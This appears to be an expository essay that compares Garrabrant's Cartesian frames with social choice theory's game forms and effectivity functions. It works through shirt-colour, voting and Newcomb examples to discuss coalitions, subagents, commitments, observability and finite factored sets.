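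The original shirt table passes this test. Its four outcomes are distinct, so a·h(e) can equal g(a)·e only if g(a) = a and h(e) = e. The tensor therefore has one environment and equals the true frame of the pair, whose single column contains ww, wb, bw and bb.

The same/different table fails it. If we swap the two rows, every "same" becomes "different" and vice versa, and swapping the two columns has the same effect. Letting g and h both be swaps therefore satisfies the condition. No other pair of functions does except the identity, so the tensor has two columns:

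| Person 2 and person 1 | As chosen | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| White and white | same | different |
| White and blue | different | same |
| Blue and white | different | same |
| Blue and blue | same | different |

Every row contains both outcomes, so the only set the team can force is {same, different}. The real pair can force either outcome by agreeing on what to wear.

The second column belongs in a game with a referee who looks at the shirts and announces "same" or "different", and who can choose to lie. Person 2's table then has four columns, one for each combination of person 1's shirt and the referee's honesty. But white with an honest referee gives her the same outcomes as blue with a dishonest one, and blue with an honest referee gives her the same outcomes as white with a dishonest one. Merging these duplicates leaves her with the table she had without the referee. The same is true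 for person 1, so adding the referee changes only the pair's table.

This example proves that the members' frames don't determine the coalition's frame. An effectivity function has a separate entry for the pair, so it differs between the two games. The pair can force all three non-empty sets of outcomes without the referee but only {same, different} with the referee, although each individual's powers are the same in both games.

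For any two disjoint coalitions K and L, K ∪ L can force every set that the tensor's team can force. Let z be a joint strategy for everyone outside both coalitions. Then g(a) = (a, z) and h(b) = (b, z) satisfy the condition, and the resulting column is the one that K ∪ L faces when the others play z. Every column of the coalition's frame therefore occurs in the tensor, which has the same rows. Any further columns can only make it harder to force a set. The team can still force at least the overlaps that superadditivity requires, so if K can force X and L can force Y, the team can force X ∩ Y.

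Both of these gaps can be real. The table counts the sets that the two shirt-wearers can force together, depending on how much detail the outcomes contain:

| What the outcome records | Overlaps of individual powers | Tensor | Actual pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Whether the shirts match and, if not, who wears which | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Only whether the shirts match | 1 | 1 | 3 |

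In the middle case, the outcomes are "same", wb and bw. Person 2 ensures {same, bw} by wearing white, and person 1 ensures that set too by wearing blue. The two sets overlap in {same, bw}, yet together the two choices produce exactly bw. The tensor includes this power because its only column is the actual one. Swapping rows and columns no longer works as a second environment, since wb and bw are distinct and each occurs only once. The two frames together therefore contain more information about the pair than the two individuals' lists of powers do.

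The tensor is always right when the outcome records every player's strategy. In that case, a·h(b) and b⋆g(a) are the same outcome only if h(b) includes the choice b, g(a) includes the choice a, and both include the same strategies z for everyone else. Since this must hold for every a and every b, z can't depend on either. The columns are therefore exactly the joint strategies of the players outside the team. If we describe outcomes in less detail, the columns may no longer match those strategies, so merging outcomes before forming the team may give a different result from merging them afterwards.

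### Spurious environments

Garrabrant calls the extra columns spurious environments, but whether they are spurious depends on the interpretation. In one of his examples, either of two people can destroy the Earth by pressing a button. The tensor of their frames has one column for the actual game and another in which the Earth is destroyed whatever they do. The second column would be correct if a third person also had a button.

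Majority voting produces more of them. Take the vote between x and y with three voters, and let the outcome record only the winner. After we merge duplicates, voter 1's frame has three columns: y wins regardless, voter 1's vote decides, and x wins regardless. Voter 2's frame is the same. Their tensor, with duplicates merged, has six columns:

| Votes of 1 and 2 | Voter 3 decides, votes y | Majority, 3 votes y | Voter 2 decides | Voter 1 decides | Majority, 3 votes x | Voter 3 decides, votes x |
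|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | y | x | x | x | x | x |
| x and y | y | y | y | x | x | x |
| y and x | y | y | x | y | x | x |
| y and y | y | y | y | y | y | x |

Only the two majority columns describe the actual vote. There, voters 1 and 2 can elect x by both voting for it, but the team in the full table can't, because voter 3 might be a dictator who wants y. All six columns would be right if chance determined, after the votes were in, whether the majority or one particular voter decides. Each voter's own frame is the same under that procedure as under simple majority rule.

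A sub-tensor is a tensor with some of its columns deleted. We can delete columns only if we can still recover each member's frame. Let V be the set of columns we keep. If we move the choice of b into the environment, the table with rows A and columns B × V must be the same as C after we merge duplicates. If we move the choice of a instead, the table with rows B and columns A × V must be the same as D.

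The button example has two sub-tensors, one with both columns and one with only the actual column. We can't keep only the column in which the Earth is always destroyed, because each person's frame contains a case in which the Earth survives. The same/different shirts example has three sub-tensors, because either column alone is enough to recover both people's frames.

The frame of K ∪ L is always among the sub-tensors of C_K and C_L, again up to duplicates. Conversely, every sub-tensor whose three sets A, B and V are non-empty is the frame of a two-person coalition in some three-player game form, with V as the third player's strategies. These sub-tensors are therefore the coalition frames consistent with the members' frames, but we need to know the game to tell which one is the frame of K ∪ L.

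The full tensor is the most conservative entry on this list, because it includes every environment that any other entry includes. If the tensor's team can force a set, the two members could force it together in every game that gives them these frames. Superadditivity is a weaker guarantee of the same kind, based only on the members' powers.

### Agents after a commitment

An additive subagent is an agent with some of its options removed. Formally, C is an additive subagent of D if there are sets X ⊆ Y and Z and a function f from Y × Z to W such that, after we merge duplicates, C is the table of f with rows X and columns Z, and D is the table of f with rows Y and columns Z.

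If person 2 commits to white, her new frame lacks the outcomes wb and bb. Every coalition's table in the shirt game contains all four outcomes, so no coalition has this frame. Moving a member's choices between the agent and the environment can't remove outcomes as a commitment can. A multiplicative subagent's table contains the same outcomes as the larger agent's table because both list all the values of one function f.

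An agent's commitment can also increase its environment's power. Once person 2 has committed to white, person 1 can force either ww or bw on their own. The inclusion of the remaining rows is a morphism from the committed agent's frame to the original one, so committing never gives the agent more power or its environment less.

In a game form, the corresponding operation is to remove some of a player's strategies, which changes every coalition's frame. Coalitions that include the player lose rows and may lose powers, while the others lose columns and may gain powers.

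We can also choose which options to keep by specifying the desired outcomes. For a set S of outcomes, Garrabrant's operation Commit_S keeps only the rows whose outcomes are all in S. At least one row remains exactly when the agent can ensure S. Person 2 can commit to {ww, bw} by keeping only white. If she tries to commit to a match, {ww, bb}, she loses both of her rows.

The pair can commit to wearing matching shirts. Their joint frame has the rows ww, wb, bw and bb, and the commitment keeps only ww and bb. Removing shirts from the two wardrobes can't have the same effect, because both people need both colours to keep both matches possible, and they could then still mismatch. An additive subagent can keep any set of joint strategies, but removing individual strategies from a game form always leaves every combination of those that remain.

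The same issue arises with laws. A dress code that requires the shirts to match would ban two of the four combinations without banning either colour. Peleg excludes such cases by assuming that a coalition can't break the law by coordinating strategies that its members may legally use.

### Every subagent in two steps

The general definition of a subagent covers both teams and commitments. C is a subagent of D if C's agent takes part in a game whose outcomes are D's options. Let M be the table of that game, with C's options as rows, a set U as columns, and m(a, u) as the option of D in row a and column u. After we merge duplicate rows and columns, C must be the table in which a played against u and f yields m(a, u)⋆f, where f is an option of D's environment. For a football player, M shows how the player's and team-mates' choices together determine what the team does.

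Garrabrant's decomposition theorem states that C is a subagent of D if and only if there is a frame C′ such that C is a multiplicative subagent of C′ and C′ is an additive subagent of D. In other words, D's agent first makes a commitment, and C's agent is then a member of the resulting team. The proof constructs C′ from M:

1. Let B′ be the set of D's options that occur somewhere in M, and let C′ be D with only the rows in B′. This is an additive subagent of D by definition.
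2. Every row of C′ is now m(a, u) for some a and u. We can therefore relabel its rows with the pairs (a, u), repeating some of them. Moving u into the environment gives C, so C is a multiplicative subagent of C′.

The converse holds because both special relations are cases of the general one, and a subagent of a subagent is again a subagent.

Suppose the two shirt-wearers agree to match. Each proposes a colour, and they both wear blue if both proposed it and white otherwise. Person 2's frame is now this:

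| | Person 1 proposes white | Person 1 proposes blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 2 proposes white | ww | ww |
| Person 2 proposes blue | ww | bb |

Person 2 is a subagent of the original pair, but neither a multiplicative nor an additive one. The relation isn't multiplicative because two of the pair's four outcomes are missing. It isn't additive because the pair's frame has one column, and deleting rows can't turn that into two different columns. The intermediate frame has only the rows ww and bb. The pair first commits to matching, and person 2 is then one of two people who decide on the colour.

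For a social choice theorist, the theorem adds a way to combine two operations that game forms keep separate. Any part one agent can play in another's decision amounts to membership in a coalition whose joint strategies have been restricted in advance. The restriction may rule out combinations of strategies, as in this example, rather than individual strategies.

We can usually reverse the two steps as well. If M has at least one column, then for each of D's options missing from M, we can give C's agent an extra option that imposes it in every column. The enlarged agent is a multiplicative subagent of D, and becomes C's agent by giving up the extra options. In the example, person 2 would start with the power to dictate wb or bw and then give it up. This works because Garrabrant's definitions let us add options that the original game form did not give her.

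Subagents also differ from coalitions in that two different frames can each be a subagent of the other. Suppose only the colour of person 2's shirt matters, and she can wear white, wear blue or let person 1 decide:

| | Person 1 would pick white | Person 1 would pick blue |
|---|---|---|
| Wear white | white | white |
| Wear blue | blue | blue |
| Let person 1 decide | white | blue |

The pair's frame has one column with the entries white and blue, and person 2 is a multiplicative subagent of the pair. But if she gives up the third option, the two columns of her frame become duplicates and her frame turns into the pair's, so the pair's frame is also an additive subagent of hers. Two different coalitions can't contain each other in this way. Person 2 and the pair can force exactly the same sets, so a subagent need not be strictly smaller or weaker.

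A companion theorem characterizes morphisms in terms of commitments alone. There is a morphism from C to D exactly when we can turn C into D, apart from duplicates, by deleting columns and then adding rows. The intermediate table has C's options as rows and D's environment options as columns, and its entries are the common values a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f.

We can use this to describe how a coalition grows. When a newcomer with a strategy y joins K, we first delete the columns of K's table in which the newcomer plays anything other than y. The remaining columns are what K would face if the newcomer had committed to y. We then add rows for all the joint strategies in which the newcomer plays something other than y.

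## What changes when the agent's boundary can be moved?

A game form starts from a list of n players, so it can divide the world only into a group of players and the rest, which gives 2ⁿ possible divisions. Garrabrant starts from a set W of outcomes, and any table with entries in W is a frame. The agent can therefore be one part of a person, or a person together with some of their surroundings.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents this as an advantage over game theory, which it says cannot represent agents that intersect other agents. That is true of individual players, which a game form cannot divide, but not of coalitions. In a three-player game form, the coalitions {1, 2} and {2, 3} share player 2, and the convexity condition for strong equilibrium compares the powers of such overlapping coalitions.

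### Moving a choice across the boundary

Rohin Shah gives an example in an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* about Cartesian frames. Alice either cooks and picks a recipe, or eats out and picks a restaurant. If she knows two recipes and likes three restaurants, she has five options. We can externalise the choice between cooking and eating out, just as Garrabrant externalised the first digit of Yosef and Zoe's number. The environment then makes that choice, and the new agent picks both a recipe and a restaurant, one for each case, which gives it 2 × 3 = 6 options. Shah compares this agent to the lower level of a planning system, which has to pursue whatever subgoal the higher level sets.

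In general, let B be a partition of A into groups, and let A/B be the set of functions q that pick one member q(b) from each group b. Garrabrant and colleagues define two operations:

- Move the choice of group out. The new frame is (A/B, B × E, ⋆), with q⋆(b, e) = q(b)·e.
- Keep the choice of group and move the rest out. The new frame is (B, A/B × E, ⋄), with b⋄(q, e) = q(b)·e.

In both cases, the new agent is a multiplicative subagent of the old one.

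Internalising moves a choice from the environment to the agent. We partition the environment's options E into a set F of groups and let the agent pick a group f as well as its own option a. The environment picks a function q that selects one member of each group, and the outcome is a·q(f). If we internalise the choice between cooking and eating out, we get Alice back. The agent now has 2 × 6 = 12 options, but only five are distinct.

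We can also specify the groups by a property of the outcomes. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of definitions from Garrabrant's series, starts from a partition of W. Two of the agent's options belong to the same group if, whatever the environment does, they lead to outcomes in the same part of the partition.

### In and back out

Externalising and internalising are not always inverses. In Shah's example, the environment already determines whether it rains, so externalising the rain changes nothing. Internalising it afterwards then produces an agent that controls whether it rains.

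The opposite order is more informative. The example starts with the table in which the two shirt-wearers dress at the same time and person 2 is the agent.

1. Internalise person 1's colour. The agent now picks both colours, so we have the pair's frame, with four rows and one column.
2. Externalise his colour again. The rows form two groups, {ww, wb} and {bw, bb}. The environment picks a group, and the agent names one outcome from each.

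The agent has four options, which are exactly person 2's four plans when she dresses second. Moving his colour into the agent and back out has made her able to respond to it. Repeating the two steps has no further effect.

Garrabrant uses this as another definition of observability. A partition of W is observable if the agent has no options, or if internalising and then externalising the partition gives back the same frame, apart from duplicates. Person 2's frame changes in the simultaneous case because she could not observe his colour to begin with.

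### Part of a person

Now suppose that person 2 dresses second, and keep as the agent only the choice she makes if person 1 wears white. The choice she makes if he wears blue becomes part of the environment:

| | He wears white | He wears blue, she would wear white | He wears blue, she would wear blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| White if he wears white | ww | bw | bb |
| Blue if he wears white | wb | bw | bb |

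This part of person 2 can veto wb by choosing white or ww by choosing blue. It can't rule out bw or bb, which appear in both rows, so it controls nothing, whereas person 2 as a whole controls four sets. If we assume person 1 wears white, only the first column remains and the part alone determines the outcome.

Reinhard Selten had already divided players in this way in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). His agent normal form gives each of a player's information sets its own agent, with that player's payoffs. This let him give every decision its own small chance of a mistake and test whether an equilibrium relied on unreasonable choices at positions that correct play would never reach. Person 2 has two information sets, one for each of person 1's colours, and the table above is the frame of one of Selten's agents. Without the payoffs,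 his construction for this example is a three-player game form, and every division of the players is again a coalition against the rest.

Frames add the freedom to divide her in other ways. Her four plans differ on three yes-or-no questions:

| Plan | White if he wears white? | White if he wears blue? | Does her colour depend on his? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always white | yes | yes | no |
| Always blue | no | no | no |
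| Copy | yes | no | yes |
| Contrast | no | yes | yes |

The answers to any two of the three questions determine her plan, so there are three ways to divide her into two parts. Selten's construction uses the first two questions, because the game tree has an information set for each. The tree has no point where she decides whether to let her colour depend on his, but a frame can treat that decision as an agent. That agent would be very weak, because neither of its options excludes any outcome.

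The operations on frames also require us to decide which part can respond to the other. In Selten's form, neither of her two choices depends on the other. If we instead group her plans by what she does when he wears white, and keep only the choice of group, the environment can make her choice for blue depend on what the agent picks. This adds two columns to the table. If we group the plans by what she does when he wears blue, and move that choice out, the agent can respond to it:

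| Relation between the choice we keep and the choice we move out | Rows | Columns | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither depends on the other (Selten) | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| The choice moved out may depend on the one kept | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The choice kept may depend on the one moved out | 4 | 4 | 8 |

We give the sizes after merging duplicates. The agent can ensure the same three sets in all three tables: {ww, bw, bb}, {wb, bw, bb} and W. The environment's powers are also the same in all three, so these ways of drawing the boundary give the same effectivity function.

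### Describing the world in less detail

Besides moving the boundary, we can change how much detail the outcomes contain. If p is a function from W to a set V of coarser outcomes, let p(C) be the frame we get by replacing each entry a·e with p(a·e), as we did earlier with payoffs. For a subset T of V, let p⁻¹(T) be the set of all outcomes in W that p sends into T. Then

T ∈ Ensure(p(C)) if and only if p⁻¹(T) ∈ Ensure(C).

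To prove this, take any option a. The outcome p(a·e) is in T exactly when a·e is in p⁻¹(T), so the row of a in p(C) lies inside T exactly when its row in C lies inside p⁻¹(T).

The same argument works for preventable and controllable sets, and for the beta-powers of any coalition. We can therefore compute the coarse effectivity function from the detailed one without using the table. For example, if we record only whether the shirts match, the set {same} corresponds to {ww, bb}. Person 2 could not ensure {ww, bb} when the two dressed at the same time, so she cannot ensure {same} either.

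Coarsening the set of outcomes can hide an agent's control. Shah deliberately picks an unnatural agent, the atmosphere, which either traps sunlight or doesn't, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. If all four combinations are separate outcomes, the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped. If the outcomes are instead "hot" when both things happen, "neutral" when one does and "cool" when neither does, the atmosphere can still prevent "hot" by letting sunlight escape and prevent "cool" by trapping it. But either option can lead to "neutral", so the atmosphere no longer controls anything.

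Observability behaves differently. If an agent can observe p⁻¹(T) in the detailed frame, it can observe T in the coarse one, because options that lead to the same detailed outcome also lead to the same coarse outcome. But the converse fails. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in his series, Garrabrant gives the example of an AI that has to say whether a number is prime. Working out the answer makes it hot. It can also answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and become hot for no reason. The outcome records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the AI is hot:

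| | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and answer correctly | prime, right, hot | not prime, right, hot |
| Compute and answer incorrectly | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | prime, right, cool | not prime, wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | prime, wrong, cool | not prime, right, cool |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | prime, right, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
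| Waste energy and say "not prime" | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, right, hot |

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need a conditional policy for every pair of options. One such policy would match "say 'prime' without thinking" when the number is prime and "say 'not prime' without thinking" when it isn't. This policy would have to be right every time and stay cool, but no row does both.

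If we leave out the temperature, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows are the same as the table in which person 2 dresses second, except for the names, so the AI can now observe whether the number is prime. Garrabrant concludes that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact in question.

The AI can guarantee a right answer at either level of description, because the first row does so in both tables. Both effectivity functions therefore include this power. In the detailed table, the AI has this power even though, by the formal definition, it cannot observe the answer to the question. Observability is thus a poor test of whether an agent has some piece of information, because an agent that leaves a trace of having used the information fails the test.

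A coarse outcome doesn't specify the missing details, so going back to detailed outcomes requires a way to choose them. Garrabrant lets the environment choose. If we add details this way and then remove them, we get back the original frame, apart from duplicates. But the agent can lose control over details that are removed first and then restored. For example, the AI could originally guarantee that it stayed cool by answering without thinking. If we remove the temperature and then restore it, the environment decides whether the AI becomes hot, so the AI can no longer guarantee that it stays cool.

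Garrabrant and colleagues connect levels of description with the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of "small worlds". When we simplify a decision, what guarantees that the best act in the simplified version is also best in the full one? The theorem about ensurable sets gives a partial answer. If the coarse outcomes still include everything the agent values, each option guarantees the same minimum value at both levels. But if the AI also cares about staying cool, the coarse table is misleading because it leaves out the heat from computing.

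### When the environment predicts the agent

Every cell of a table contains an outcome, so both theories assume that any choice by the agent can occur with any choice by the environment. That assumption is reasonable for two people dressing in separate rooms, but doubtful when the environment predicts the agent's choice.

In Newcomb's problem, let the columns be "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", and suppose the predictor is never wrong. The table still says that someone who takes both boxes when the opaque one is full gets $1,001,000, although this can never happen. We can remove the impossible cells in two steps:

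1. Internalise the contents of the box. The agent now chooses the contents as well as which boxes to take, so there are four rows and one column.
2. Have the agent commit to the two rows in which the prediction is correct.

The remaining rows are "take one box", with the outcome $1,000,000, and "take both boxes", with the outcome $1,000. In this frame, the agent controls whether the box is full, even though the predictor filled it or left it empty earlier. Frames can therefore represent a reliable predictor. But we took these two steps only because the predictor is reliable in the story, not because the theory requires them.

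A game theorist could instead pretend that the predictor moves second. The predictor then has four strategies, one of which is to fill the box if and only if the agent takes just that box. This strategy gives the right outcomes, but the model reverses the order of events.

Neither approach works if the agent can see inside the opaque box before choosing. The agent could then plan to take both boxes if the opaque one is full and only the opaque one if it is empty. Any prediction would be wrong, so the plan has no possible outcome when the predictor is infallible. We have to delete that plan's row, and then the agent can no longer observe the contents.

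This limitation is general because, by the lemma about columns, every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set of outcomes. A prediction that changes with the agent's choice has different values within a single column, so the agent cannot observe it. An agent in a Cartesian frame therefore cannot observe an accurate prediction of its own choice and still have a real choice to make.

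In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Garrabrant said that Newcomb's problem need not involve a loop if the predictor is opaque to the agent, because a single fact, what the agent will do, determines both the contents of the box and the choice. Real loops appear when the agent can partly simulate the predictor, because it might see a prediction of its own action and then do the opposite. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a less detailed version of the agent's own reasoning that comes earlier in a logical order, whatever the physical order. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions the same idea in a footnote. Frames can already represent different levels of detail, but Garrabrant's account of time does not show how to put those levels in a logical order.

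### Where should the boundary go?

Frames don't determine which division of the world is right. Shah warns readers not to expect a result for finding agents inside a neural network. His atmosphere example shows that the definitions apply equally well to things that nobody should model as agents. He considers a frame appropriate if we already treat some part of the world as able to make choices and want to understand its perspective.

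This is a fair defence of frames as a language, but it means accepting that they offer no test of agency. Social choice theorists rarely face this problem, because a constitution or a set of voting rules names the people who have rights. Those rules justify the theorists' list of players, although the list is less flexible than a frame.

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that we can only judge whether a system has agency relative to a reference frame, so there may be no single right answer. They use "frame" more broadly than Garrabrant does, to include not only the boundary between the system and its surroundings but also other commitments, such as what counts as the system's goal. Their argument supports comparing several boundaries, but not treating all of them as equally useful.

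Another objection is that frames assume free choice. Shah points out that we therefore cannot apply them directly to deterministic physical laws. If everything that happens follows from the past, only one cell of the table can ever occur. For Shah, a frame models what agency looks like from the inside.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also describes how this perspective might fit into the physical world. We can imagine the world as one static object. Within some part of it, viewed at a particular level of detail, the state of one thing may determine the state of another, whatever the rest of the world is like. Choosing an option and getting a result would be a special case of such a local function. This explains why parts of a deterministic world might look like agents, but not which options to put in the table. Sen's question about who decides which strategies count therefore has a counterpart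 even when no rights are involved.

### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant became dissatisfied with frames for a related reason. He told Filan that he had wanted to derive time and similar notions from something more basic, but that the theory still took the function from A × E to W as given. It also assumed that A × E was a product, so that one could change the agent's option and the environment's option independently. He wanted to explain that independence, which led him to finite factored sets.

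A factorisation of a set is a collection of ways to partition it, such that choosing one part from each partition always leaves exactly one element. Person 2's four plans have four factorisations. One has a single partition that puts each plan in its own part. The other three each have two partitions, because the answers to any two of the three yes-or-no questions about her plans identify exactly one plan. Garrabrant hopes that statistical data can show which factorisation is the most basic.

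Suppose person 2 picks her plan by tossing two unfair coins. The first makes her wear white with probability 0.9 if he wears white, and the second makes her wear white with probability 0.8 if he wears blue. The answers to Selten's two questions are then independent. But the chance that her colour doesn't depend on his is 0.8 if the first coin comes up white and 0.2 if it comes up blue. Someone who recorded enough of her plans would therefore have a reason to prefer Selten's way of dividing her.

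This helps us choose between ways of dividing an agent, but it doesn't identify the agents. In a factored set, Garrabrant counts one set of choices as a subagent of another if, once we know the larger agent's choices, the subagent's choices give us no further information about the world. A football player would be a subagent of the team if the player affected the match only through what the team did. But the condition stays the same if we swap the subagent and the world. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove this symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could but saw no good reason to do it, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He also said he felt a little more confused than before about how to define agents in factored sets.
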